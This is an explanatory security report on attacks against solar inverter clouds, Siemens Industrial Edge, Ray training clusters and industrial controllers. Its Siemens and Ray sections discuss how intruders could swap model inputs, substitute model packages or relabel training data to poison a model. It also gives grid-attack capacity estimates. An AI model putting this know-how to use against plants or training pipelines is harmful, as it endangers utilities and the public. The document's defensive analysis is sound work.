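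Supply and demand on a grid have to match from moment to moment. When supply falls short in Europe, the frequency drops below its normal 50 hertz. Goerke, Märtz and Baumgart, in *Who Controls Your Power Grid?*, explain that European operators keep 3,000 megawatts of reserve that can reach full power within 30 seconds. If the frequency still falls to 49 hertz, operators have to cut off some customers to save the rest, which engineers call load shedding. An earlier model by Dabrowski and colleagues put the power an attacker would need to control for this at 4,500 megawatts. The median rooftop system in Germany has a peak output of 8 kilowatts, so the number of inverters is:

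4,500,000 kW / 8 kW ≈ 563,000

Forescout gives this figure as 536,000, apparently with two digits swapped. Goerke and colleagues calculate that it would be 3.9% of the rooftop systems expected in Germany by 2030. Forescout instead compares 4.5 gigawatts with Europe's total solar capacity of about 270 gigawatts and concludes that an attacker would need to control less than 2% of inverters.

Both percentages assume full sun. If panels produced a third of their peak, the attacker would need about 5% of Europe's capacity instead of 2%, and at night the attack would not work.

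The more important problem is that an attacker who exploits one vendor's cloud reaches only that vendor's inverters. Forescout puts Growatt's installed capacity at 300 gigawatts worldwide, but does not name Growatt among the dominant suppliers in Europe. If Growatt had 6% of European capacity, matching its share of world shipments in 2022, it would have about 16 gigawatts there. An attacker would have to take over 28% of that to control 4.5 gigawatts, even in full sun. Taking over more than a quarter of a vendor's customers is much harder than "less than 2%" suggests. A flaw in the cloud could in principle reach them all, but so many account takeovers would be hard to hide. Bao and colleagues suggest that vendors log who signs in to which devices and from where, because an attack on this scale would look very different from normal use.

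The argument is stronger for the largest vendors. Forescout cites a Dutch study by the security company Secura, which found that Huawei and Sungrow each have enough capacity in the Netherlands alone to reach the threshold. Forescout found significant flaws at Sungrow but none at Huawei.

An attacker exploiting the charger flaw would raise demand instead of cutting supply. Goerke and colleagues estimate that such an attack would take about 331,000 electric cars charging at an average of 13.6 kilowatts. Since at most a fifth of cars charge at the same time, the attacker would need access to about 1.65 million. The researchers judged attacks on a single neighbourhood's transformer implausible, because such an attack would take about 121 solar inverters on one transformer and the researchers expect only 38 to 79 by 2030.

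### Objections to the 4.5-gigawatt figure

Hui, Karumba and colleagues (2025), in *Destabilizing Power Grid and Energy Market by Cyberattacks on Smart Inverters*, argue that earlier estimates, including Goerke's, may overstate the danger because they ignore inertia. The heavy spinning parts of conventional generators store energy, which slows any change in frequency and gives the reserves time to respond. In their model the frequency changes at the rate

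df/dt = (f_n / 2) × ΔP / K

Here f_n is the normal frequency, ΔP is the gap between supply and demand in megawatts, and K is the stored energy in megawatt-seconds. With 6,400 megawatt-seconds, a sudden loss of 240 megawatts would at first lower the frequency by about 0.94 hertz per second. Doubling the stored energy would halve that rate.

Those numbers come from one Australian state on a December morning in 2023, when rooftop solar supplied 1.93 of the 2.67 gigawatts in use. Demand adds some inertia, so the real fall would be slower. But in the simulation the frequency still reached the first stage of load shedding, which disconnects 15% of demand, after about 4.4 seconds. The 240 megawatts were only about 12% of the rooftop solar running at the time. Hui and colleagues answer "yes-and-no" to whether such attacks are a genuine threat. An accidental loss would probably do little harm, but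 a carefully planned attack on a small grid with little reserve could do a lot.

Their paper also contains some evidence that grids can withstand large losses. In March 2021 a cloud bank over Western Australia cut rooftop output by around 300 megawatts within a few minutes, and the frequency fell only to 49.5 hertz. That loss was larger than the simulated one but much slower. Hui and colleagues also concede that they cannot measure the inertia of demand precisely, that coordinating so many hijacked devices in secret would be difficult, and that operators would disconnect the devices once they noticed.

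The half-million figure also applies only to home systems. Reversemode (2026) reports flaws in inverters from Siemens, Ingeteam and Fimer, affecting tens of thousands of units that total tens of gigawatts. Each unit averages very roughly a megawatt, so a few thousand could add up to 4.5 gigawatts.

Growatt's portal is not the only one with an open API. Slides from INL, a US national laboratory, describe a flaw in Solarman, a platform that many inverter makers share. The flaw let researchers create valid access credentials for any account. Solarman claims to manage 195 gigawatts.

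### Replies from government and industry

In November 2024, before *SUN:DOWN* appeared, the Dutch government said it was "very unlikely this will be a problem". berthub.eu's *The gigantic and unregulated power plants in the cloud* criticizes the government for giving no reasons. The blog argues that governments should either remove the central ability to switch off gigawatts of solar power or regulate whoever has that ability as an energy company.

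The solar industry acknowledges the risk. *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability*, which the consultancy DNV wrote for the trade association SolarPower Europe, proposes that companies control large groups of small solar systems only from places with security equivalent to the EU's. SolarPower Europe also wants mandatory security controls designed for solar equipment.

Restricting where control takes place would address the fear that a foreign manufacturer or its government might misuse its own access. It would have done little against the Growatt flaws, which let outsiders in through the portal regardless of where its servers were. Mandatory security controls would have helped if they included testing whether one customer could open another's records.

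Grid operators could also limit the damage. Hui and colleagues suggest that operators hold more reserve when solar output is high, instead of sizing it mainly for the failure of a conventional power station. Bao and colleagues agree that this would make an attack much harder, but warn that consumers would pay for the extra reserve.

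## Siemens Industrial Edge: an interface that did not check its callers

Nobody has published evidence that Growatt's flaws affected a trained model. Siemens' Industrial Edge is a closer match for the system Gupta and Yao had in mind, because it runs AI models on computers beside factory equipment. In 2026 Siemens disclosed two flaws in it that let outsiders bypass authentication.

### Apps and models beside the machine

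An Industrial Edge device is an edge computer that runs apps in containers, which are packages holding a program and everything it needs to run. According to Siemens' *Industrial Edge Architecture for IT and Production*, the Industrial Edge software runs on industrial PCs, network equipment, operators' touchscreen panels, certified devices from other makers, and ordinary servers. A central program called Industrial Edge Management adds new devices, installs apps, and sends out firmware and settings. A company can run it on its own servers or let Siemens host it.

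Siemens' *AI Suite on Industrial Edge* describes how the platform runs and updates AI models, using circuit board inspection as an example. Cameras photograph each board, and a model running in the AI Inference Server on the edge device passes or fails it without needing a cloud connection. The images and results also go to storage, and data scientists use them to retrain the model. They package the new version with a Siemens toolkit, and another program, the AI Asset Manager, sends it to the inspection stations and can also restore an earlier version. Microsoft documents the same process on its own cloud, where Siemens' software downloads each new model through a link that itself grants access.

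Siemens says that without the Asset Manager, updating fifty stations at three sites would take fifty manual operations. The same convenience would help an attacker who gained control of the Asset Manager. These descriptions come from Siemens, which also reports that Audi uses the platform to detect weld splatter on car bodies.

### The January flaw

On 13 January 2026 Siemens published CVE-2025-40805, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. Some API endpoints, the addresses at which a device accepts particular requests, did not properly enforce authentication, so an attacker on the network could act as a legitimate user without logging in. The attacker would first have to learn the identity of such a user (GCVE, *CVE-2025-40805*, 2026).

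Siemens has not said what form this identity takes. If it is a username or email address, the condition is weak, because people do not treat either as secret.

Siemens describes a failure of authentication but classifies the flaw as an authorisation bypass. Both can be true if a device accepted the identity in a request without proof and then applied that user's permissions. Growatt's identifier flaws were similar because a value chosen by the caller determined which records would open. The usual remedy is to take the user's identity only from a verified login and to test every endpoint without logging in. Siemens lists role-based permissions and multi-factor authentication among the platform's protections, but neither helps at an endpoint that skips authentication.

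### What a score of 10.0 measures

Siemens gave the flaw 10.0, the highest possible score, under both version 3.1 and version 4.0 of CVSS. The score combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much harm could follow. It does not measure how likely an attack is. Siemens rated this one as exploitable over a network, with low complexity, no account and no action by a user. It rated the possible loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, and judged that the harm could spread beyond the device itself. For flaws that can spread in this way, version 3.1 uses the formula:

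score = min(1.08 × (impact + exploitability), 10)

Siemens' ratings give an impact of 6.05 and an exploitability of 3.89, so the result before the cap is 10.7.

The need to know a user's identity does not lower the score, though one could argue that it makes the attack more complex. Rating the complexity as high would reduce exploitability to 2.22 and the score to 9.0, which is still critical. The assumption about harm to other systems can affect the score more, as it did in the low score for Growatt's charger flaw.

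CISA made a separate assessment on the day of publication. It recorded no exploitation, which in its scheme means neither evidence of attacks nor a public demonstration of how to carry one out. It also judged that attackers could automate an attack and that a successful one would have "total" technical impact. The entry was unchanged on 15 November 2026, but it still had its original January timestamp, so CISA may not have reviewed it since. No public report of an attack seems to have appeared.

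Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-40805* gave the flaw an EPSS score of 0.08% in early May 2026. EPSS is a statistical estimate of the chance that attackers will use a flaw within 30 days, and about three quarters of catalogued flaws scored higher. The low score is some reassurance for a plant whose devices are hard to reach from outside, though such estimates probably miss much of what happens inside factory networks.

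### What an impostor could reach

Neither Siemens nor CISA describes what an attacker could do to an app or a model after impersonating someone. The possibilities below are inferences from Siemens' product documentation.

The damage would depend first on whose identity the attacker used. A forum post by Siemens (2023) explains that a group's permissions may let its members only start and stop an app. An impostor with those permissions could still stop the app that inspects circuit boards. Administrators can do much more. Siemens' *Industrial Edge* (2020), an early security manual, warns that they have "extensive access and manipulation options", although details may have changed since.

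**Applications.** An impostor with an administrator's permissions could probably remove or replace apps. Models are part of this risk. According to Siemens' *AI Inference Server*, staff can import models through the user interface or receive them remotely, and the server includes a Python interpreter. As in Boadu and colleagues' pipeline, a model package holds program code as well as weights, so someone who can import one might run their own code or substitute a model without corrupting any training data.

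The Inference Server's settings specify which sensor feeds each input of the model. Suppose a model uses bearing temperature and motor current to assess a pump, and an impostor swaps the two inputs. The model file would be unchanged and would pass any integrity check, but the model's output would be worthless.

Images and results from the device help train the next version of the model. If an impostor could alter them before they left the plant, the retrained model might learn the wrong patterns and then be deployed to every station. This route comes closest to Gupta and Yao's warning. It also takes the most steps, since the attacker would need control of the app that collects the data, and the faulty model would have to pass the data scientists' validation.

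Edge devices connect to industrial controllers. According to the 2020 manual, Siemens' own connector can only read from controllers unless the customer enables writing. A plant that had enabled it would face a greater risk, because a false value could reach the equipment.

The main uncertainty is whether the apps check their users separately. In its notice about the second flaw, Siemens treats "app specific authentication" as a separate protection. If the Inference Server has such a check, an impostor on the device might not reach the models. Siemens has not said whether the false identity would also work inside apps. Its ratings for lost integrity and for harm to other systems suggest it did not expect the damage to be minor.

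### The April flaw in the management system

The second flaw, CVE-2026-33892, was in Industrial Edge Management, a program staff can use to open remote connections to devices. The program did not properly enforce authentication on those connections. According to Siemens' *SSA-609469* (2026), published on 14 April, an attacker could exploit the flaw only if the remote connection feature was on for the device and the attacker had identified the header and port that the connections use.

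An attacker who met these conditions could open a network tunnel to the device but would still face the device's own security features. That partly explains the lower score of 7.1, since Siemens rated each kind of damage as low. In its scoring, Siemens also assumed that a user has to take some action, but it does not explain which action.

The flaw affected three products, and fixed versions of all three were available when Siemens published the notice. CISA's *ICSA-26-111-11* (2026) repeated the notice a week later. The edition that Siemens hosts is not listed as affected, and Siemens does not say whether that edition never had the flaw or had already been fixed.

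The two flaws could be worse together, because an attacker who exploited the April flaw still had to pass the device's own checks, and the January flaw was a gap in those checks. A plant that had not patched either flaw may have lacked both protections. This is again an inference, because Siemens does not connect the two flaws and the tunnel may not lead to the endpoints affected in January.

Siemens and CISA advise customers to restrict network access to the products. This helps more here than it would have helped Growatt's customers, because most of the vulnerable software sits inside the plant instead of in a vendor's cloud. The 2020 manual already advised against opening the management system through the internet. But restricting access does little against an intruder who is already on the plant's network, such as one using a contractor's infected laptop.

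### Who received a fix, and when

Siemens divided the January flaw between two notices, one for its own devices and one for the Industrial Edge Device Kit, which other manufacturers use to build theirs. CISA's *ICSA-26-015-08* (2026) reproduces the device notice with 66 entries, and CISA's *ICSA-26-015-09* (2026) reproduces the kit notice with 42. Together with Siemens' later update, they give this record:

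| Product | Entries | First fixed version | Fix available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator panels | 51 | V21 | 13 January 2026 |
| Industrial PCs | 7 | V3.1 | 13 January 2026 |
| Software-only devices | 3 | V1.24.2 | 13 January 2026 |
| SCALANCE edge computers | 2 | V2.2 | 13 January 2026 |
| IOT2050 gateway | 1 | V1.25.1 | 13 January 2026 |
| Automation workstations | 2 | V1.3 | 12 May 2026 |
| Device kit V1.24 | 2 | V1.24.2 | 13 January 2026 |
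| Device kit V1.25 | 2 | V1.25.1 | 13 January 2026 |
| Device kit V1.5 to V1.23 | 38 | none | no fix planned |

The January dates are the latest possible, since some fixed versions may have come out earlier. The 108 entries list products rather than individual machines, and many differ only in their housing or mounting. The 51 panels come in only six screen sizes. Siemens does not say how many devices customers have installed.

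Siemens did fairly well with its own products and had fixes for 64 of the 66 entries when it disclosed the flaw. Fixes for the other two, both workstations, came 119 days later. In the meantime the flaw was public, and Siemens' only specific advice to the workstations' owners was to limit network access to trusted parties. Growatt took almost as long to fix its portal but finished before CISA published the flaws.

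Where a fix existed, owners had to check which version applied to their device, because the fixed releases for Siemens' own devices have six different version numbers. A SCALANCE edge computer on V2.2 is safe from this flaw, but an industrial PC on V2.2 is not. Panels on older major versions have no smaller patch, so their owners must upgrade to V21, which probably needs more testing than a patch would before it goes onto a production line.

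The kit has the weakest record of fixes. Siemens fixed only the newest two of its 21 version lines, each of which comes in versions for two types of processor. For the other 19, Siemens writes "Currently no fix is planned", but adds that manufacturers can move from an unmaintained line to a newer one that includes the fix. Supporting 19 old lines would be expensive, and few software companies would do it.

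The owner of a finished device cannot make this move alone. Siemens' *Industrial Edge* explains that outside manufacturers, called device builders, develop the device, integrate Siemens' software, and test and maintain the result. The kit's programming interface connects Siemens' software to the device's own Linux system, and the builder has to supply one side of that connection. A builder that moves from V1.12 to V1.25 may therefore have to adapt and retest its own code before it can offer an update, which its customers then have to install. If the builder has stopped supporting the device, the owner may have no update to install.

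Owners may not know that they have a problem, since a device's label is unlikely to show which kit line its maker used. Siemens tells them to consult the security notice for their device. Siemens's own notices list no other manufacturer's products, so readers cannot use them to count how many of those are vulnerable. Siemens has named Weidmüller's u-control M4000 as one outside device in the programme, but this does not show whether the M4000 ever had the flaw.

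Buying hardware from another company does not always create this dependence. Siemens also sells Industrial Edge Own Device, software that turns another maker's PC into an edge device. Siemens maintains that software itself and had a fix for it in January. The dependence comes from who maintains the software, which is one reason a mixed fleet is hard to defend.

Siemens' *SSA-014678* (2026), the original kit notice, was still in its first version at the end of July, with no fixes added for the old lines. None of these notices includes the number of plants that have installed the available fixes. Industrial Edge Management can send firmware to many devices at once, which should make updating easier for plants that use it, but CISA advises operators to assess the effects on their plant before making defensive changes.

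## Ray: attacks through an unauthenticated job interface

Nobody has publicly reported an attack on Siemens' platform, but since at least early 2024 attackers have been breaking into clusters that run Ray through an API that doesn't require authentication by default. Ray usually runs in the cloud tier, where companies train models, so these attacks put intruders much closer to training than the Growatt or Siemens flaws did.

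### Software that runs whatever code it receives

Ray is an open-source framework that runs a Python program across a cluster, which can range from one laptop to thousands of servers. It includes libraries for preparing datasets and for training, tuning and serving models, according to its page on PyPI, the public store of Python packages. Developers of very large models need a framework like this because the weights do not fit in one machine's memory. The company Anyscale maintains Ray, and the project joined the PyTorch Foundation in autumn 2025, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray*. Ray is downloaded about 15 million times a month, sometimes by automated systems, according to pepy.tech's *ray*.

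People start work on a cluster by submitting a job, which is a program for Ray to run. Ray accepts jobs through its Jobs API, hosted alongside a web dashboard, and does not distinguish a training experiment from an attacker's script. The *Security* page of Ray's official documentation warns that anyone who can reach the API or dashboard can run any code on the cluster.

### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

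In late 2023, researchers including the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed four of them in version 2.8.1. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was the missing authentication on the Jobs API, which Anyscale denied was a flaw.

OSV's database record *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) gives the Ray flaw a severity of 9.8. Siemens's January flaw scored 10.0 because its ratings, otherwise identical, assume that harm can spread beyond the affected system.

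Anyscale argues that because Ray is designed to let every legitimate user of a cluster run any code on it, whoever sets up the cluster has to control who can reach it. Ray's developers tell them to do this outside Ray, by isolating the network or adding a proxy that checks each caller. Anyscale agreed that Ray should have authentication eventually. According to Oligo Security, the company that first reported attacks through the Jobs API, Anyscale postponed the work because it was complex and could break existing installations.

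According to Oligo, many ready-made templates for installing Ray make the dashboard listen on all of a machine's network connections, which can expose it to the internet without the user intending it. The industry experts Oligo consulted did not know that the dashboard included a Jobs API. The public catalogue of flaws also marks the entry as "disputed", which leaves open whether it is a flaw, and many scanning tools skip such entries. A security team's scan could therefore miss an open cluster.

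I think Oligo has the better argument about defaults, though Anyscale is right that authentication alone would not make Ray safe to put on the internet. If the network is the only barrier, one wrong firewall rule gives a stranger control of the whole cluster, and many Ray users are data scientists with no security training. OT engineers also long assumed that their networks could be trusted.

Some platform companies take responsibility for securing Ray clusters. Version 3.0 of Red Hat's OpenShift AI automatically applies network isolation and authentication to every Ray cluster that customers create. Anyscale's hosted clusters also have authentication.

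### Authentication arrives in stages

Ray's developers have since changed their position in practice by adding optional token authentication in version 2.52.0, released in November 2025. All machines and users of a cluster share the same secret token. Within days, researchers recorded a new flaw because the option was off by default. GCVE's *GHSA-gx77-xgc2-4888* (2025) includes Anyscale's reply that it planned to make token authentication the default.

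That change is partly complete. Version 2.59, released on 2 October 2026, turns on authentication for clusters that a script starts on the user's own machine. Version 2.61 will extend this to every cluster, but the newest release in late November 2026 was 2.60.1. According to Ray's guide to the current release, users must still turn on authentication for remote clusters. If a user starts a cluster's main machine by hand and has no token, Ray logs a warning and runs without authentication.

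From version 2.61, Ray's main machine will not start without a token unless the user explicitly opts out, according to the guide for that version. This is a much better default, because forgetting to set a token will stop the cluster from starting instead of leaving it open. But it will arrive about three years after the original report and help only people who upgrade. In the quarter around the release of 2.59, the most downloaded version was the older 2.56.1, with 14% of downloads.

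The token never expires, and Ray stores it unencrypted by default. Ray also has no access controls to separate one developer's permissions from another's, so someone who steals the token can do anything on the cluster. Ray's developers therefore describe the token as an addition to network isolation.

### The first campaign

Oligo discovered both known campaigns and named them ShadowRay and ShadowRay 2.0. It sells software that monitors running programs for attacks, and it argues in its reports that such monitoring is needed, so its broader claims deserve some caution. But other organisations support the basic facts. MITRE, which catalogues attackers' methods, lists the first campaign. Anyscale responded to Oligo's evidence by releasing a tool that checks whether a cluster is open to outsiders, although it described the affected clusters as "misconfigured".

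In its first report, published in March 2024, Oligo said it had found hundreds of compromised clusters. Most were already giving attackers remote control or running cryptocurrency miners, which use a victim's processors to earn digital money. The machines attracted attackers because many had graphics processors, which were expensive and scarce at the time.

Attackers stole password hashes, scrambled forms of passwords that they can try to crack. Oligo also found many other secrets on the machines:

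- passwords for production databases
- private keys for logging in to other machines
- tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe
- tokens for Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that allowed their holder to overwrite existing models

Oligo lists these as exposed, which doesn't prove that attackers copied or used them. But an intruder with full control of a machine could have read them, so the owners had to treat them as stolen.

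The intrusions may have been long, but Oligo's claim that attackers held some machines for at least seven months is uncertain. The earliest miner that it dates appeared on 21 February 2024, at most about six weeks before the report. The seven-month figure relies on an internet address that had accepted connections since 5 September 2023. This does not prove that a break-in had happened by then, and the period from that date to the end of March 2024 is slightly less than seven months.

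Oligo also valued the machines and computing power that attackers might have taken at almost a billion dollars. It put the top price of renting one machine for a year at $858,480, so a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 of the most expensive machines for a year. The estimate reflects what the hardware could cost to rent, and the attackers presumably earned far less. One of their accounts ranked 148th of 3,216 in its mining pool, a group of miners who share their earnings.

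### The second campaign

In November 2025 Oligo reported a second campaign by different attackers. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a group calling itself IronErn440 that used Ray's own scheduling to run miners on every machine in a cluster. The group used captured clusters to search the internet for more open ones, so the attack partly spread itself. It shut down rival groups' miners and limited its own processor use to about 60% to avoid attention. Lumelsky and Elbaz also found a tool for overloading websites, and they think a language model wrote some of the attackers' code because it contained the kind of comments such models leave.

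The attackers stole login details for a production database from at least one victim. On another compromised system, Lumelsky and Elbaz found a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets. They describe it as exposed but do not report that the attackers copied it. SecurityWeek's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign* also mentions the archive.

Lumelsky and Elbaz think this campaign may have begun in September 2024, fourteen months before they reported it. They directly timed only one intrusion, a remote-control connection that stayed open for 22 hours.

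Removing the attackers' accounts did little because the clusters were still open and the attackers only needed somewhere else to keep their files. GitLab, a code-sharing site, took down the group's files on 5 November, and by 10 November the attackers were using GitHub. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, and they had a new account within two hours.

### Exposed servers and compromised servers

Lumelsky and Elbaz report that more than 230,000 Ray servers are exposed to the internet. They write that "a portion" are vulnerable or already compromised, without giving a number, and that some are honeypots, decoys that researchers run to attract attackers.

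SecurityWeek blurs the distinction between exposed and compromised servers. After giving the 230,000 figure, it says that many servers belonging to startups and research organisations "have been compromised". Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote that many of the exposed servers belonged to such organisations.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of clusters | Compromised, first campaign | Oligo Security |
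| Thousands of servers | Compromised, first campaign | Oligo Security |
| 315 hosts | Affected worldwide, 28 March 2024 | Censys |
| More than 230,000 servers | Exposed, November 2025 | Lumelsky and Elbaz |
| No figure given | Compromised, second campaign | Lumelsky and Elbaz |

Oligo's two figures for the first campaign are compatible, since a cluster usually contains many servers. The count of 315 comes from *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) by Censys, a company that scans the internet. It is much lower than Oligo's, perhaps because an outside scan detects only the machine that hosts a cluster's dashboard.

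The growth in exposure is also uncertain. Lumelsky and Elbaz compare the 230,000 exposed servers with "the few thousand" they saw in the first campaign, but a caption in the same report gives the increase as tenfold. A rise from 3,000 to 230,000 would be about 77-fold. The number of exposed servers has probably risen a lot, but I would not rely on a more precise claim.

### The flaw that reached developers' own machines

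A second flaw, CVE-2025-62593, is easier to judge because Ray's developers accepted it and fixed it in version 2.52.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes an attack on people who run Ray on their own computers. Ray tried to block requests from web browsers by checking how the browser identified itself, but a web page open in Firefox or Safari could change that identification. A malicious site could therefore run the attacker's code on a visiting developer's computer.

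The reports of exploitation are credible. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026 and gave federal agencies until 20 August to fix it or stop using the software. The fix had been available for almost nine months by then. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) gives the same three-day limit and adds that attackers can also use the flaw against other Ray installations on a nearby network. Neither article identifies a victim or explains what the attackers did.

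This flaw weakens Anyscale's argument about controlled networks. Even if a developer's laptop is behind a good firewall, the browser is behind it too and passes the attacker's request to Ray. A token should help, because a malicious page would not have it. This may justify turning authentication on for local clusters first, although the clusters that the ShadowRay attackers took over do not get it until version 2.61.

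### Stolen computing power and altered models

An attacker who controls a Ray cluster controls machines that train models. *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins's study for IBM's security testing team, lists the main parts of a training system. Data scientists write and run experiments in notebooks, which sometimes contain login details. Rented cloud machines, including Ray clusters, do the training and may hold its code and data. Artifact stores keep the weights from each training run, and a model registry tracks the versions that are ready for use. Credentials on a Ray cluster can also give an attacker access to the notebooks, artifact stores and registry.

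Oligo warned in 2024 that attackers could damage a model's accuracy or infect it during training, but neither of its reports on the two campaigns describes a victim's model or dataset being altered.

Oligo documented a different kind of damage. Suppose a water utility trains a pump model in ten hours, and a miner takes 60% of the cluster's processors. If training speed depends only on processing power, the job now takes 25 hours. The utility pays more but gets the same model. The attackers may also kill the job. Their scripts shut down programs that used more than 25% of a processor, which a training job easily could, and Lumelsky and Elbaz report that attackers often ended legitimate work. The utility would then have to restart the training, but its data would be intact.

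If the intruder instead relabelled some readings from the faulty pump as normal, training would finish on time, but the model might learn to miss that fault.

The lack of reported alterations is only weak evidence that none happened. Oligo learned what the attackers did largely from running programs and the history of submitted jobs, where a miner is easy to see. A change made over a remote-control connection might leave no trace in either. To rule out tampering, a victim would have to compare its models and data with copies the intruder could not reach, and Oligo does not report any victim doing so.

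The attackers' motives probably explain more. Mining makes money immediately and requires no knowledge of the victim's business. Altering a model usefully requires understanding what it does, and it benefits only attackers who gain from the model's failure. Criminals who mine cryptocurrency have little reason to alter models, but a saboteur who wanted to harm a power company might.

Other attacks on AI systems in August 2026 also involved credential theft and cryptocurrency mining. *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers exploited a flaw in MLflow, a tool for tracking and registering models, to steal credentials and secrets. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes credential theft and mining on exposed AI systems, including gateways that pass requests to language models. The MLflow case is more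 telling because a model registry is an obvious place to swap one model for another.

The Ray attacks confirm part of Gupta and Yao's warning. Attackers ran malicious scripts through an API and stole data, at least in the form of credentials. The claim about badly trained models still lacks a public example from these attacks.

### Who the victims were

Oligo names no victim of either campaign. It says victims of the first campaign came from education, cryptocurrency, video analytics, medicine and biopharmaceuticals, among other fields. Health care is critical infrastructure, but Oligo does not say whether any of the medical companies treated patients. For the second campaign, Lumelsky and Elbaz mention startups, research labs and cloud-hosted AI systems among those with exposed servers. Neither report mentions an electricity, water or transport operator.

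Many AI products include Ray, so an operator could depend on it without knowing. A utility that buys a fault-detection model, for example, may never learn what software the supplier used to train it. The utility could ask whether the supplier's training clusters are reachable from the internet and whether they require authentication. After an intrusion, it would also want to know whether the supplier can rebuild the model from data stored outside the cluster.

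Ordinary measures could have prevented most of the ShadowRay break-ins. A firewall rule would have blocked outside access to the Jobs API, and an authenticating proxy would have protected clusters that needed remote access. Storing fewer passwords and cloud credentials on the machines would not have stopped the mining, but it would have left the intruders much less to steal.

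## Scripts against industrial controllers in 2025 and 2026

Attackers have reached power and water operators through the industrial controllers that run their equipment. In 2026, US agencies warned that some of these attackers were using AI to write their scripts.

### The US advisory on Siemens controllers

The Siemens S7 series is a family of industrial controllers common in factories and utilities. In August 2026 five US agencies warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) that attackers are searching the internet for S7 controllers with outdated software or weak protection. The attackers use AI and public information to write scripts, which they disguise as ordinary monitoring tools. These scripts can read and change a controller's memory, its configuration and the program that runs the machinery.

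The agencies list five product lines as targets, from the S7-200 to the S7-1500, including S7-1500 models that perform safety functions. The sectors most at risk are manufacturing, energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities.

The agencies call the threat active, but they report no damage and do not say how many victims there are. They think the attackers are mainly exploring targets, testing scripts on particular controller models and preparing for later disruption. According to the agencies, attackers have already gone beyond scanning by logging in to poorly protected controllers and reading and writing data in their memory.

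The evidence about AI's role is weaker. The agencies say that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to write a working script, but they give no measurements and do not explain how they know that AI wrote these scripts.

Their advice is mostly basic:

- List every S7 controller and install the available security updates, after testing them.
- Make sure no controller is reachable from the internet.
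- Set passwords, and require a second login factor for remote access.
- Look for connections at odd hours, or changes that match no work order.
- Compare each controller's firmware with a trusted backup copy.

They also ask owners to share the advice with contractors who have remote access, because an owner may not know that a contractor's connection has left a controller exposed.

The agencies suggest one-way gateways, where appropriate, for connections to the historian, the database that stores a plant's readings. These readings are a natural source of training data for AI models. A one-way gateway lets them out and nothing back in, so an attacker could not use that connection to reach the controllers, but the plant also could not use it to deliver a new model.

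The agencies do not say who the attackers are. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) suggests a link to reports that suspected Iranian state-backed hackers had targeted water systems in several US states. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven states within six months, causing flooding and loss of pressure. Other attackers put a British gas-turbine plant out of action for four days.

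### The Polish attack of December 2025

The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes coordinated attacks that caused damage on 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms. The attackers targeted at least 30 wind and solar farms, a heat and power plant serving nearly half a million customers, and a manufacturer. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, identifies another target, a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people.

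Each of the wind and solar farms had a remote-access device that anyone could reach from the internet and that did not require a second login factor. Companies in this industry often reuse accounts and passwords, so one stolen password may have given access to several sites. Much of the equipment inside the sites still had its factory-set password.

The attackers damaged the units through which the grid operator monitors and controls each site remotely. On most of these units, they replaced the firmware with a corrupted copy. A signature check could have rejected the copy, but only one of the four firmware versions in use was new enough to support the check, and nobody had switched it on. Even with the check on, a known flaw would have let an attacker bypass it. The same problem could affect the AI models that plants download, because a signature protects a plant only if the device verifies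 it.

The attackers also reset network equipment and changed its passwords and addresses, which made repairs slower.

**The large heat and power plant.** CERT Polska found suspicious activity in this plant's network dating back to March 2025, though it could not confirm that a single group was responsible for all of it. On 29 December the attackers launched a program that destroys files. It had started on more than 100 machines when security software detected changes to decoy files and stopped it. Antivirus software had not detected the program.

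At the smaller plant, the attackers stopped Siemens controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. They got in through a private mobile network that a grid operator used to communicate with energy sites. The network was configured to let any connected device contact any other, including a controller at the plant with a factory-set administrator password. CERT Polska found in surveys that this network configuration was common in Poland.

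The controllers were from the S7-300, S7-1200 and S7-1500 lines, which are all on the US list, although the US agencies do not mention the Polish attack. The attackers first connected to them on Christmas Day, four days before the attack. An alarm for connections at odd hours, which the US agencies recommend, could have alerted the plant then.

Maintenance was under way during the attack, so the plant's staff assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake and reported the failure only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks. By then, staff had reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups. This shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs, and Siemens confirmed that they could not be recovered. Other plants may have recorded similar attacks as ordinary faults.

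CERT Polska attributes the attack to Static Tundra, a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service. But according to The Hacker News (2026), the security companies ESET and Dragos attribute it, with moderate confidence, to a different group.

### What kept the power flowing

The attack did not interrupt heat or electricity for customers. The wind and solar farms lost their remote link but kept generating because the attackers did not attack the generating equipment. The attackers' access might have let them disrupt generation too, but CERT Polska reports that losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

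Polish grid operators typically require sites to communicate with them over a simple serial link, which also helped to protect the operators' own networks from intruders at the sites. But the operators had set no rules for the administrative side of the mobile routers that carried this traffic, and the attackers used one of those routers to reach the private mobile network.

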